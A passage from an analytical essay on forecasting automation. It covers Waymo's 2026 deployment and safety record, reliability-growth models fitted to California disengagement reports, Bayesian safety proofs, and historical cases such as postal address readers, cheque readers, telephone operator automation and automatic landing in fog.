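Waymo gave more than 400,000 rides a week in February 2026 and now operates in 15 American cities (Hong 2026, *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*). In one week of October it added nearly 250 square miles in five areas (Lambert 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). The fleet had at least 3,800 cars in September. Herger (2026), in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, lists them by city and estimates about 4 million rides a month in total. That is probably too high, because it starts from 1.4 million rides a month in the San Francisco Bay Area alone, whereas the state regulator's data, as Hubbard reports them, show 1.53 million for all of California in September. Scaling up California's total by the state's share of the fleet gives about 2.8 million.

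The safety evidence is strong. Waymo compared its cars with human drivers in five metropolitan areas over more than 270 million driverless miles, up to the end of June 2026. It found that its cars had 95% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries and 82% fewer with any injury, regardless of fault. It put the reduction in injury crashes at 841, which implies that its cars had about 185, or one every 1.5 million miles, compared with roughly one every 265,000 miles for human drivers. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it matches the human death rate. Waymo's total is close to that, but its record includes a death. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car.

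These are the company's own comparisons, but the insurance institute, which has no stake in Waymo, reached a similar result with a stricter definition of a crash. Its researchers counted only the crashes in reports from 2021 to 2024 that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer of these crashes than human drivers. The results ranged from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 35% fewer in San Francisco, except in Austin, where the sample was small and Waymo had 4% more. Quartz (2026) reports the objection that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads that the company has already mapped. The results may therefore not apply elsewhere, though the human drivers in the comparison drove in the same areas.

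Outsiders cannot do this calculation for other companies, because American rules require operators to report crashes but not miles, and only Waymo voluntarily reports its mileage. For example, the researchers counted 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise but could not calculate a crash rate. A forecaster would therefore have lacked the data to fit a failure curve to the whole industry.

Long-tail failures have also continued. Waymo recalled about 1,200 cars in May 2025 to fix software that let some of them run into gates and chains, and about 3,000 in December after cars drove past stopped school buses. The Austin school district had reported more such violations after an earlier software change. Also in December, a power cut turned off traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars can treat a dead light as a four-way stop, but many sent requests for confirmation to the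 company's remote staff. The requests piled up, and cars stood still in junctions until Waymo suspended the service. In 2026 Waymo halted freeway rides for more than two months, resuming them at the end of July.

Baidu's Apollo Go is the largest operator in China. It reported more than 250,000 driverless rides in its best week of October 2025, a level Waymo had reached in April. Pony.ai and WeRide run smaller fleets there. Services in Europe are only beginning, with launches planned for London, Munich and Zagreb, according to International Finance.

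### Has cost taken over?

Once safety no longer required drivers in the cars, cost should decide how fast the service spreads, and there is some evidence that it does. Hong reports that the Alphabet division that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter of 2026 on revenue of $372 million. Even if Waymo gave 12 million rides in those three months, as Herger's estimate implies, the loss comes to about $170 a ride. The division has other businesses, and much of the loss probably comes from development and expansion, so this is not the cost of one more trip. But investors are clearly still paying for Waymo's growth. The company raised $16 billion from them in February and borrowed another $5 billion in October.

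Empty driving also adds to costs. In California, Waymo's cars drove 47.9% of their miles without a passenger in the third quarter, up from 41.1% in the second. They drive these miles on the way to pickups or while waiting for requests. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown ahead of demand. Human taxi drivers also have empty miles, but a company whose cars are empty for nearly half their miles needs cars that are cheap to build and run.

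Waymo's cheaper design is a van called the Ojai, whose sixth-generation equipment has 13 cameras and four lidars, down from 29 and five in the previous generation. Washenko (2026) reported in *Waymo Ojai vans are now available for all riders in three cities* that Waymo fully released the van in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles in August. The timing fits the idea that lower costs come after reliability. Waymo put its expensive cars on the road first, and had logged more than 270 million driverless miles when it opened the cheaper van to all riders in those cities.

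The need for remote staff is the other possible reason for the delay. Waymo's cars in California stopped for help from a person 161,824 times in the third quarter, or about 4.9 times per 1,000 miles. Like the agent in the customs example, the cars hand doubtful cases to a human, which Lee's 2010 terms ruled out. The work is not expensive. If each request took five minutes, it would fill about 18 eight-hour shifts a day for a fleet of some 2,000 cars. But requests can arrive all at once, as they did in the power cut, so the company has to employ enough people for its busiest hour. The location of these workers has also become a political issue, since Senator Ed Markey questioned a Waymo executive about operators based in the Philippines.

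The help rate was also flat from the second quarter to the third, while collisions fell from 291 to 201 on 18% more miles, so cars can become safer without needing less help.

Baidu's record in China suggests that vehicle price may not be what sets the pace of deployment now. Baidu said in 2024 that its newest robotaxi cost under $30,000, while Krafcik had in 2021 compared the price of a fully equipped Waymo to that of a Mercedes S-Class, which is several times more. Yet Baidu reached 250,000 weekly rides about six months after Waymo did. The comparison is suggestive at best, because fares and wages are lower in China, which makes a cheap car less of an advantage there.

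Safety still determines where the cars may drive, including whether they can use freeways. The number of cars in those places depends on cost and on the work of mapping cities, building depots and winning permits.

### Late by years, or wrong in kind?

Optimists can fairly say that the forecasts were wrong only about timing. Brin predicted that ordinary people would be able to ride in self-driving cars within five years, and it took eight. Judging by the hindcasts of Nagy and colleagues, an error of that size would be ordinary for a cost forecast. Passengers in 15 cities now ride in self-driving cars, more safely than if they drove themselves.

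Sceptics made errors too. In the blog post *I was wrong about self-driving*, one admits to having assumed that unusual situations would keep reliability from ever rising high enough. Reliability rose past the level where he or she expected it to stop, and extending the trend in the failure rate would have given a better forecast than expecting the rate to stop falling.

The defence works for the first driverless service but not for mass use. Musk forecast a million robotaxis for 2020, and Waymo's fleet had about 3,800 in September 2026. If that number doubled every year, it would pass a million in late 2034, fourteen years late. Zimmer's forecast that self-driving cars would provide most Lyft rides is similarly far from coming true. The forecasters assumed that fleets would replace human drivers soon after a car could drive itself, and most of their error came from underestimating that gap.

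People still make the same mistake with newer data. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* noted that Waymo's weekly rides rose from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, and that at this rate they would probably reach a million by early 2026. In February 2026, Waymo was giving a little over 400,000 rides a week. By September, its rides in California were growing about 50% a year, which is fast for a taxi company but much slower than the 25-fold rise in two years that eWeek had extrapolated.

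*The 2030 Self-Driving Car Bet* describes another bet, between the programmers Jeff Atwood and John Carmack, for $10,000 to charity. Carmack wins if level 5 cars, which can drive in all conditions, are commercially available to passengers in major cities by 1 January 2030. Waymo's cars are level 4, which means they need no supervision but work only in certain areas and conditions. No level 5 car exists yet, according to the insurance institute.

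## Did reliability-growth models forecast self-driving better?

None of the famous forecasts of self-driving cars started from a failure rate, although California had collected suitable data since 2014. From 2018, several research groups fitted reliability-growth models to the state's disengagement reports. Their curves fit past data closely and could give reasonable forecasts about a year ahead, but were badly wrong over longer periods. The curves also could not predict when a driverless service would start unless someone first chose the disengagement rate at which it would launch.

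### What the reports count

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) required a yearly report from every company with a permit to test self-driving cars on the state's public roads. Each report covered December to November and listed every car's monthly mileage and the place and cause of each disengagement, meaning a takeover that followed a technical failure or in which the driver needed to step in for safety. Companies did not have to include testing in simulation, on private roads or in other states. They could also leave out cars running under a deployment permit, the licence for commercial service, according to California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026).

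Companies applied these rules differently. According to The Robot Report, they listed 6,570 disengagements in total for 2023, but Cruise and two others listed none, even though Cruise had an accident that October. Cruise listed none partly because most of its test miles had no safety driver on board to take over. Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *Mixed Messages on MaaS Market Readiness* puts Cruise's testing that year at more than 2 million driverless miles and 580,000 miles with a safety driver.

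The DMV warned against using the reports to compare companies, and in April 2026 it adopted rules that dropped them. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that companies had to report even precautionary and routine takeovers, so the data "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Companies must now report system failures, stranded cars, hard braking and mileage, including mileage from commercial services.

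### Fitting curves to the reports

Merkel (2018), in *Software Reliability Growth Models Predict Autonomous Vehicle Disengagement Events*, fitted two curves to each company's cumulative disengagements against distance, using reports up to 2017 for Waymo and Cruise, the two companies with enough data. Waymo had driven more than 1.4 million miles in California and Cruise about 141,000, while no other company had reached 10,000. In Musa and Okumoto's model, failures keep coming but ever more slowly. The Gompertz curve is S-shaped, so failures start slowly, speed up and then level off at a fixed total. Musa and Okumoto's model had a typical error of about 2.5 disengagements for each company, compared with 5.7 and 7.6 for the Gompertz curve.

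Merkel then ran a hindcast, fitting the curves to the first two-thirds of the months and comparing them with the rest. The Gompertz model did not produce a plausible curve. Musa and Okumoto's model forecast slightly too few disengagements for Waymo and too many for Cruise, but was broadly right. Merkel showed the errors in charts but gave no separate error figure for the held-back months.

In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2020) tested eight models on Waymo's record instead of choosing one in advance. After each disengagement, they used every model to forecast the distance to the next. They then checked whether the stated probabilities were right. If a model often gives a 30% chance that the next disengagement will come within 2,000 miles, it should come that soon about 30% of the time. Goel and Okumoto's model,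 which assumes that all faults are equally common, was too optimistic. Two models associated with Littlewood were too pessimistic, and Musa and Okumoto's came closest.

The researchers also recalibrated the models, correcting each new forecast for the bias in the earlier ones. If a model has regularly put the next disengagement too far away, the correction shortens its forecast. The models then agreed much better, although Goel and Okumoto's was still the most optimistic. The researchers compared overall accuracy by the probability each model had given to the distance that actually occurred. By this measure, Goel and Okumoto's was the least accurate of the five models they plotted, at least after the 400th disengagement.

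The best estimate was a median of 7,000 to 8,000 miles to the next disengagement. If disengagements happen at random, that implies an average of 10,000 to 11,500 miles, close to the 11,017 that Waymo (2019) reported for 2018. It is unclear whether the estimate was a true forecast or already used data from 2018. Zhao and colleagues describe 51 months of data, which would include 2018, but their count of 528 disengagements seems to match Waymo's reports only up to November 2017.

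*Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (Hong, Min and colleagues, 2021) covers four companies from December 2017 to November 2019. Waymo had 224 disengagements in 2.7 million miles, Cruise 154 in 1.3 million, Pony.ai 43 in 191,000 and Zoox, another robotaxi developer, 58 in 98,000. The paper compares three standard curves with a spline, a flexible curve that doesn't assume a particular shape, using a score that penalises extra parameters. The spline scored best for every company except Zoox, which suggests that real progress was more irregular than the standard curves allow.

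Among the standard curves, the Gompertz scored best for Waymo and Cruise, the opposite of what Merkel had found. Its score for Waymo was 2,769.70, against 2,769.78 for Musa and Okumoto's model (lower is better), a difference too small to tell the two apart. The researchers found that disengagement rates had fallen at three of the companies and stayed flat at Zoox, but they did not test any forecasts against later reports.

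More recent data were harder to fit. In *Approach for a reliability proof of autonomous vehicles compared to human drivers*, Jäger, Krolo and Jäger (2025) studied Waymo cars that entered service in San Francisco between April 2019 and November 2022. Disengagements that Waymo blamed on software appeared only between January 2021 and April 2022. Their rate rose, then fell after about six months of use. A power law like Duane's can only rise or fall steadily, so it fitted badly, and the researchers concluded that they could not use it for forecasting. Disengagements caused by faulty perception, such as failing to detect an object, did not become rarer.

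### The curves after 2019

Only Hong and colleagues published enough detail to extend their curves and compare them with later reports. The forecasts in the table are new calculations that do not appear in their paper. The Gompertz column extends their published curves. The Musa–Okumoto column is approximate because they gave no parameters of that model for Waymo or Cruise. It uses the curve that passes through each company's average rates for 2018 and 2019. Both columns use only data up to November 2019 and match those two years' average rates to within 7%.

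| Company and year | Gompertz forecast, miles per disengagement | Musa–Okumoto forecast | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, 2020 | 25,000 | 15,000 | 29,945 |
| Cruise, 2020 | 38,000 | 19,000 | 28,520 |
| Cruise, 2021 | 143,000 | 26,000 | 42,202 |
| Waymo, 2023 | 320,000 | 22,000 | 17,311 |

The reported 2020 figures come from Crowe's *Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing* (2021), the 2021 figure from Hawkins's *Fewer robot cars are driving more miles in California*, and the 2023 figure from The Robot Report.

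The Gompertz curve's forecasts were off by a factor of 1.2 for Waymo and 1.3 for Cruise in the first year, 3.4 for Cruise in the second, and about 19 for Waymo in the fourth. The cost forecasts that Nagy and colleagues tested were typically off by a factor of about 1.5 after ten years. The difference between the two methods' errors is large, but four comparisons from two companies are too few to establish a general error rate.

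Musa and Okumoto's model was too pessimistic in the first three cases and slightly too optimistic in the last. Its forecast for Waymo in 2023 differs from the Gompertz curve's by a factor of about fifteen, although nobody could have told from the 2018 and 2019 data which curve fitted better. Data can be ample for describing the present but nearly useless for choosing between long-range forecasts.

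A reliability curve can also be far too pessimistic, as it was for Zoox. The best standard model for Zoox's early record was a constant rate of one disengagement about every 1,700 miles. In 2023, Zoox reported one every 177,602 miles, about 100 times as many miles between disengagements.

The Gompertz curve went wrong partly because it eventually improves by a constant percentage per year, however few miles the cars drive. Hong and colleagues adjusted for mileage when they counted disengagements, but their curves ran on calendar time, as Moore's law does. In the long run, Waymo's curve gains a nine of reliability every 2.5 years and Cruise's every 1.7 years, the same range Karpathy remembered from Tesla. But the reported improvement did not stay that steady, and Waymo's figure for 2023 was worse than its figure for 2020.

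### From a rate to a date

Even with a good reliability curve, a forecaster has to choose a target rate to predict deployment. Waymo's rate in California was about one disengagement per 30,000 miles when it opened the Phoenix service in October 2020, but no public rule set that threshold, and Waymo could have waited for a better rate. Human drivers in Waymo's cities have about one police-reportable crash per 250,000 miles, so a cautious forecaster might have required disengagements to be that rare. The next table, also a new calculation, shows when the two curves for Waymo reach each target.

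| Target, miles per disengagement | Gompertz curve | Musa–Okumoto curve |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | August 2020 | Early 2027 |
| 250,000 | February 2023 | About 2127 |

With the right curve and the right target, the forecast would have been two months early, but a forecaster at the end of 2019 had no way to know which curve or target was right. Changing the target moves the Gompertz date by two and a half years. Changing the curve moves the forecast by more than six years at the lower target and by a century at the higher one.

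Most of the famous predictions were made before 2018, when there was even less data. Google's cars had one disengagement about every 1,200 miles in 2015, and Waymo's had one every 5,595 miles in 2017. If that rate of improvement had continued, Waymo would have reached 30,000 miles per disengagement in the second half of 2019, about a year before it opened the Phoenix service. That forecast would have been clearly more accurate than Musk's, but again only someone who already knew the 30,000-mile target could have made it.

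Disengagement rates also do little to predict which company will launch first. In 2023 Zoox's rate was ten times better than Waymo's, but only Waymo and Cruise had permission to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco.

### Do disengagements measure the right thing?

Merkel defends modelling disengagements instead of crashes because crashes are too rare to show a trend, and it is often hard to say who was at fault. Disengagements are common enough to fit a curve, and at least plausibly become rarer as the car gets safer. However, most takeovers prevent nothing worse than an awkward manoeuvre. Merkel also warned regulators against using disengagements as a test for approval, because companies might then tell their drivers not to take over in marginal cases.

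In *Assessing safety-critical systems from operational testing* (2020), a longer version of their study, Zhao, Salako and colleagues argue that takeovers are less closely linked to safety than they seem. A nervous driver takes over when there is no danger, and an inattentive one misses a danger that passes without harm. Drivers are also likely to trust a better car more and watch it less closely, so takeovers could become rarer partly because drivers are missing more mistakes. An update can also make the car worse, and the models won't reflect this until the next failure. The researchers recommend the models for planning tests but reject them as evidence that a car is safe. Cruise's record supports their caution, since its disengagement rate was close to Waymo's in 2020 and it lost its permits three years later.

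The miles in California's disengagement reports also understate the effort behind each improvement. Merkel noted that Waymo was moving much of its road testing to Arizona, where it did not have to disclose disengagements, and that it tested extensively in simulation. Fixes from all this work went into the California cars. Merkel responded that engineers often simulate variations on problems first found on the road. Road mileage may therefore still be a fair proxy for total effort, though Merkel left the question open.

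The most damaging objection to a long forecast is that the driving being tested changes. As Waymo's driverless service grew, more of its well-understood driving could move to a deployment permit and out of the reports, and supervised testing could then concentrate on new areas and software. This would explain why Waymo's disengagement rate got worse while its service expanded, although the reports don't separate the causes. The figures can also change abruptly. Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, reports that the distance between disengagements for Nuro, another self-driving vehicle developer, fell from 2,044 miles in 2024 to 646 in 2025.

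The data may be at fault here rather than the method. With a fixed set of roads, a consistent definition and a record of software versions, a reliability-growth model might do much better. Waymo may have such data internally, but the public reports can't be used to test this.

### Counting crashes instead

Once cars drive without anyone on board, researchers can count crashes directly, without a curve. Jäger and colleagues found 21 crashes in 1.24 million miles driven by Waymo's driverless cars in San Francisco up to February 2024. They judged from the reports that the Waymo car was at fault in five, two of which carried a meaningful risk of injury.

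For comparison, the researchers used 5.6 million miles driven by human ride-hailing drivers on similar streets in the same city. Those drivers had one crash with a meaningful risk of injury every 85,027 miles. The researchers assumed that one of the two drivers in a collision is usually to blame, so they doubled the distance to one crash caused every 170,054 miles. At that rate, Waymo's cars would have caused about seven such crashes. They caused at most two, which gives 97.6% confidence that they were at least as safe as the human drivers.

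The result depends on how the researchers interpreted sometimes vague crash reports, and on a rough correction for fault in the human-driver data. They tried to err against Waymo, for instance by counting a crash as driverless when the report didn't mention a test driver. Their method works because minor crashes are common, but for deaths, Kalra and Paddock's requirement of 275 million miles still applies.

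### Conservative Bayesian inference

Engineers usually know something about a car before it has driven those miles, such as how it performed in simulation and whether its emergency-braking system passed its checks. Bayesian statistics, which Littlewood and Strigini also used, can combine this knowledge with the road record, but it requires a starting probability for every possible death rate. Nobody can justify all of these probabilities, and when deaths are rare the result depends heavily on them.

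Zhao and colleagues ask the assessor for much less. In their main example, the assessor states only a confidence θ that the car meets its design goal, a death rate one hundredth that of human drivers. Many sets of starting probabilities are consistent with that statement. The method finds the set that gives the least confidence in the car after testing and reports that confidence, so its result is conservative.

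If no deaths occur, the worst case is simple. With probability θ the car only just meets its goal, g, and otherwise it is only just worse than the human rate, p. A slightly unsafe car is the hardest kind to expose by driving it. After n miles without a death, the confidence that the car is at least as safe as human drivers is

θe^(−gn) / (θe^(−gn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn))

Setting this to 95% and solving for n gives

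n = ln(19(1 − θ)/θ) / (p − g)

An assessor who is 90% confident beforehand needs 69 million miles without a death, a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's figure. One who is 10% confident needs 476 million. At 95% the formula gives zero miles, because the assessor already believed what the test was meant to show. Much of the proof therefore has to come from justifying the prior belief instead of from road testing. Zhao and colleagues suggest supporting that belief with simple back-up systems that engineers can verify with conventional methods, but they acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to justify enough confidence for the safety levels people want from cars.

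One death raises the requirement from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion, under the same assumptions and with 90% prior confidence. The 1.6 billion figure is a new calculation using the researchers' formula, which also reproduces their published example for one death. The requirement rises so much because the worst case now includes the possibility that a car that meets its goal would almost never kill anyone, which would make even one death strong evidence that the car doesn't meet it. Waymo's record of more than 270 million driverless miles, which includes a death, would fall well short.

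Zhao and colleagues also considered a car that moves to a new city or receives a major update. Suppose it has driven 69 million miles without a death in the first city. If the assessor is 99% confident that the car will be no less safe in the second city, it needs another 19 million miles without a death there. If the assessor is only 80% confident, the car needs about 170 million, more than in the first city, because the assessor no longer strongly believes that it meets its design goal in the new place.

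## What decided when earlier machines replaced human work?

Self-driving cars were delayed mainly by poor reliability, but they are a single technology whose mistakes can kill. Machines that read addresses and cheques, answer telephone calls and land aircraft took over work from people decades earlier, and their mistakes range from a misrouted letter to a crash. We can establish roughly when each machine first worked, when people came to rely on it, and whether its price or its errors caused the delay between the two.

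### Letters and cheques

American post offices have sorted printed addresses by machine since the mid-1960s, according to Srihari and Setlur's *Pattern Recognition at the US Postal Service*, but handwriting took another thirty years. In 1995 the Postal Service's new address-reading computers could read only 2% of handwritten addresses, according to an account by the contractor, Lockheed Martin, in the trade magazine Mailing Systems Technology. Engineers tested better software at 20 sites in late 1996, and it soon raised the share to 23%. The Postal Service installed it nationwide during 1997, and the share reached 52% in 1998 and later 89%. Route Fifty's *Postal Service's upgrades of electronic mail readers exceed target goals* (1999) dates the 2% to 1997, which would make the rise even steeper.

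A machine that failed on three-quarters of handwritten letters was worth installing across the country because its failures cost little to handle. When the computer could not match an address to the Postal Service's database, it sent an image to a remote centre, where an operator typed the address. Srihari and Setlur report that the computers could read 35% of all scanned letters in 1996 and 90% in 2004. The number keyed by hand fell from 24 billion a year to 6 billion, and the Postal Service cut its keying centres from 55 to 15.

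The Postal Service's switch to machine sorting was limited by how many letters the machines could read, rather than by price. Sorting 1,000 letters cost about $5 by machine and more than $55 by hand, according to WhatTheyThink's *Improved Recognition Technology To Save USPS $92.5 Million Annually*. Making machine sorting free would have saved another $5 per 1,000 letters, whereas each additional 1,000 letters that the machines could read saved up to $50. The Postal Service expected to save more than $92.5 million a year from one later upgrade that would raise the share of letters the machines could read by eight percentage points.

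A misread address costs more than an unread one because the letter goes to the wrong place. The contract that Route Fifty describes therefore rewarded both a higher read rate and fewer errors. Errors were much harder to measure than the read rate. *Testing and Evaluation of Real-Time Address Recognition Systems* describes a plan to collect a million images of handwritten envelopes from at least 120 sites but to count errors on only a smaller sample, because establishing the correct address for each image was extremely expensive. None of these accounts gives the error rate.

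Banks first made cheques easier for machines to read. In July 1956 engineers showed a committee of the American Bankers Association a machine that read numbers printed in magnetic ink, and the committee's recommendation led to a common standard, according to SMECC's *SRI ERMA History*. The machine sensed only the magnetic ink, so it could read numbers that had been stamped or scribbled over, and it rejected two cheques stapled together. Banks removed much of the long tail by controlling what the machine had to read. But they controlled only the numbers they printed, so a clerk still had to read the amount the customer wrote.

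Reading the amounts by machine took another forty years. One bank required a reader to get half of the cheques right with less than 1% errors, leaving the rest to clerks. A reader that American banks began using in June 1996 was among the first to meet that threshold on a realistic mix of business and personal cheques. In a test on 646 machine-printed business cheques, it read 82% correctly, got 1% wrong and rejected 17%. The previous system had read 68% correctly, got 1% wrong and rejected 31%. The new reader nearly halved the number of cheques left to clerks, with about the same error rate. It was soon reading millions of cheques a day.

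### Telephone operators

In 1985 AT&T began to study whether a machine could ask callers how they wanted to pay for an operator-assisted call. The machine had to recognise only five answers, such as "collect", meaning the person called would pay. Wilpon, an insider, writes in *Applications of Voice-Processing Technology in Telecommunications* (1994) that trials in 1986 and 1987 seemed to show the technology was accurate enough, but AT&T waited until 1992 to start installing it.

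The delay came partly because callers surrounded the command with other sounds in about 20% of cases, as in "I want to make a collect call please", while most speech recognisers of the time expected only the command. In 1990 AT&T developed a way to pick out a key word from a sentence. In field trials, the system then automated about 95% of the calls suitable for speech recognition, and Wilpon expected it to handle more than a billion calls a year by the end of 1993.

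AT&T's system passed callers to a person whenever they said "operator" or it did not understand them. AT&T expected to need 3,000 to 6,000 fewer of its 18,000 operators by 1994, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *AT&T Operators Try to Pull Plug On Technology*. The union campaigned against the system, but the company planned to install it nationwide in less than two years.

Speech recognition was also getting cheaper. Rabiner notes in *Applications of Speech Recognition in the Area of Telecommunications* that it once needed special circuit boards but by 1997 was available as inexpensive desktop software. AT&T automated operator services before the cheaper version was available. Wilpon puts the economic impact of that automation at well over $100 million a year, enough to pay for many circuit boards. Better handling of callers' extra words probably had more influence than falling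 costs on when AT&T automated.

Other telephone tasks were automated earlier or later depending on how much the machine had to get right. In 1981 the Japanese company NTT launched a banking service that had to recognize only 16 words, and it eventually handled 360 million calls a year. Speech recognition also had little competition in Japan, because more than 80% of telephones there had rotary dials and could not send keypad tones.

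Speech recognition systems had much more trouble with long numbers. When the American company NYNEX asked callers to say the number they had dialled, its system got 85% of the digits right but only 49% of the whole numbers (Yashchin and Ortel, 1991, *Experience with speech recognition in automating telephone operator functions*). Rabiner calls building a service to recognise spoken credit-card numbers before the error rate fell below 0.5% per digit "a formula for failure". Even at 0.5%, about 8% of 16-digit numbers would contain a mistake if the errors were independent.

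Wilpon also describes a forecast that failed because it set the wrong target. In 1969 the engineer John Pierce argued that speech recognition was futile because understanding speech was too difficult for any machine. Wilpon agreed in 1994 that no machine could transcribe natural speech as well as a trained stenographer. But Pierce had not foreseen that machines with very small vocabularies would be useful, and by then companies were using tens of thousands of them.

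### Landing in fog

According to The Spectator's *Fog Landings for Airliners*, the engineer F. W. Meredith told the Royal Aeronautical Society in October 1930 that air transport in fog was "immediately practicable" but involved "an element of risk". By the end of the 1930s, US Army airmen had built the first automatic landing system and tested it on a Fokker transport that Smithsonian Magazine's *The First Autolanding* calls a "lumbering hulk". The first automatic landing with airline passengers in really poor visibility came on 9 January 1969, when a Caravelle jet with 56 people on board landed at Paris Orly.

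Airlines had used parts of the technology in good weather before then. TravelUpdate's *Which airline made the world's first autoland in passenger service?* lists several competing claims to the first automatic landing. In June 1965 a British Trident automatically raised its nose for touchdown with passengers on board, in clear weather. In February 1967 a Boeing 727 made a completely automatic landing on a scheduled flight, in conditions that did not require one.

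These dates suggest that the price of the equipment did not cause the last part of the delay. The Trident's makers designed it from the outset with automatic landing in mind, according to Airways magazine, and an airline that had already paid for the equipment would gain most by using it in fog. The French operator of the Caravelle needed regulators' approval before it could do so. That approval came in November 1968 after more than five years of flight tests, according to a post in the pilots' forum thread *Trident Autoland*. In Britain, the requirements for such landings were still only technical notes and working drafts in 1968.

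In clear weather, a pilot can see the runway and correct a bad automatic landing, but in thick fog the pilot may see it too late. The same equipment was therefore easy to supervise in 1965 but had to work reliably without that check in 1969. Early designs were not built to land unsupervised. Charnley's *Blind Landing* describes a British system that switched from radio guidance to a magnetic cable and a radio altimeter for the last part of the descent. It had a single channel, so no second set of equipment could take over if it failed.

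If French regulators in 1968 had a target anywhere near the American limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, test flights alone could not have shown that the Caravelle met it.

### A tally of four

The table treats the four cases alike. Its last column is a judgement based on the histories above.

| Work | First working system | Regular use | Price | Errors | What was still short |
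|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading handwritten addresses | 1995, reading 2% | Nationwide from 1997 | $5 per 1,000 letters, against $55 by hand | Share read rose from 2% to 89% | Share of addresses read |
| Reading cheque amounts | Before 1996 | Banks from June 1996 | No figure | Share read rose from 68% to 82%, with errors steady at 1% | Share of cheques read |
| Handling operator calls | Trials in 1986 and 1987 | From 1992 | No figure, but savings above $100 million a year | 95% of suitable calls automated | Understanding callers' extra words |
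| Landing aircraft in fog | 1930s | First passengers in 1969 | No figure | No figure, but more than five years of tests before approval | Evidence of safety |

On this reading, errors rather than price delayed all four machines, but the acceptable error rate varied enormously between jobs. The address reader went into national use when it could read fewer than one letter in four, whereas an automatic landing system had to work practically every time. The acceptable rate depended mainly on whether the machine could hand a difficult case to a person in time. A forecaster who predicted exactly how the address reader's failure rate would fall, but assumed the machine needed 99% reliability, would still have missed the date of its national adoption by years.

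The four cases are a small, non-random sample. All four machines eventually succeeded, and engineers wrote about them partly because they were hard to build. A machine that worked from the start and only had to become cheaper would make a less interesting history. The cost databases have the opposite bias because they cover products that already worked well enough to sell. The tally also leaves out industrial robots, for which the price of the machine may well have mattered more.

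The four cases do not test the two forecasting methods either. Nagy and colleagues tested only cost curves, and Zhao and colleagues tested only failure curves. Testing both methods on one machine would require long series of its prices and failure rates, as well as the date when people began to rely on it. Of the four cases, only the address reader has more than a few points on either curve, and it has only one recorded price.

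### When a working machine costs too much

A machine that does the work well enough can still go unused because it costs too much. Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond AI Exposure*, estimated how often this happens in computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images. They searched a US government database of occupations and picked 420 tasks that a computer with a camera might do, such as checking that a tray contains the right items. They then asked people who knew each job how accurate the work had to be, collecting about nine answers per task.

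For each task, they calculated what it would cost to build a system with that accuracy and run it for five years. Engineering alone cost $1.77 million up front and about $243,000 a year for maintenance. They added the cost of training data and computing, then compared the total with what firms of different sizes pay people to do the task.

A study of computer vision found that vision tasks account for 1.6% of pay in American businesses outside farming, and that automating them would save money for only 23% of that pay. One poor candidate for automation is a bakery whose five bakers spend about 6% of their time checking ingredients. Replacing that work would save $14,000 a year, or about $64,000 over five years at the study's discount rate. Even the cheapest system in the study, with free data, free computing and a small team of engineers, would cost about $720,000.

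If every system were that cheap, automation would be worth its cost for 49% of vision work, measured by wages. The rest is spread over too many small firms to be worth automating. If one system could do a task for the whole economy, the share would rise to 88% even at the higher price, so scale mattered more than the price of computing.

Svanberg and colleagues forecast that if the cost of a system halves every year, half of the vision work will be worth automating by 2026, though people will still be cheaper for some tasks in 2042. They also forecast that if the cost falls by 10% a year, the share worth automating will still be below half in 2042. An exponential fall in cost produces only a roughly linear rise in this share, because each tenfold drop makes automation worthwhile for a new group of smaller firms and less time-consuming tasks.

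This model combines the two views, which is rare, by treating reliability as a cost. In its formula for training data, the error rate is inversely proportional to the number of examples raised to the power 0.12. Halving the errors therefore takes about 320 times as many examples, which is far slower progress than a typical Duane curve. The formula is based on systems that were at most 95% accurate, so the estimates for the roughly 40% of tasks that need higher accuracy are extrapolations. The model also assumes that a company can always buy the accuracy it needs with enough data, which is doubtful for situations so rare that nobody has examples of them.

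Lowering the required accuracy from 95% to about 90%, with similar reductions for other tasks, raises the share worth automating to 33% at most, since engineering costs remain whatever the accuracy.

The model's weakest assumption is that a system must match the worker before it can replace any of the work. The Postal Service's address readers were far from matching human workers in 1997 and still saved a great deal of keying. Li and colleagues, some of whom worked on the earlier study, dropped this assumption by letting firms automate part of a task. They used a new survey of 3,778 people and the same number of tasks, and arrived at the 11% mentioned earlier. Giving firms another option should make automation more attractive, so the lower figure must come from other differences between the two estimates. The results are too far apart for either percentage to be precise.

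When Svanberg and colleagues compared one version of their measure with past data, it explained about 11% of the variation in unemployment risk across occupations between 2010 and 2020, barely more than the best older measure. This result is little evidence of whether the measure can estimate when a machine will arrive.

Both studies are also about systems that a company has to adapt to each task. Agents built on shared language models need much less adaptation. Svanberg and colleagues expected language to generalise better across jobs than vision does, and they thought companies would often already have the necessary text. The economics of agents are therefore probably closer to the 88% case than to the 23% case. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI*, a summary of their study, predicts that companies will first automate the tasks that are already profitable to automate, and that progress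 will then slow until systems become much cheaper or someone finds a better way to sell them.

### Slow change in organisations

Even a cheap, reliable machine may not replace much human work until people reorganise their work around it. The classic example is the electric motor, which the economic historian Paul David compared with the computer in 1990. Electric motors drove less than 5% of the machinery in American factories in 1900, about two decades after the first power stations opened, and around half by 1920. Factory owners had first replaced the steam engine with one large motor that turned the same shafts and belts. The big gains came when each machine had its own motor, because owners could then arrange the machines in the order the work required. That often meant a new building, and few owners wanted to tear down a factory that still worked. Svanberg and colleagues cite David's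 work and exclude such long-run changes from their model.

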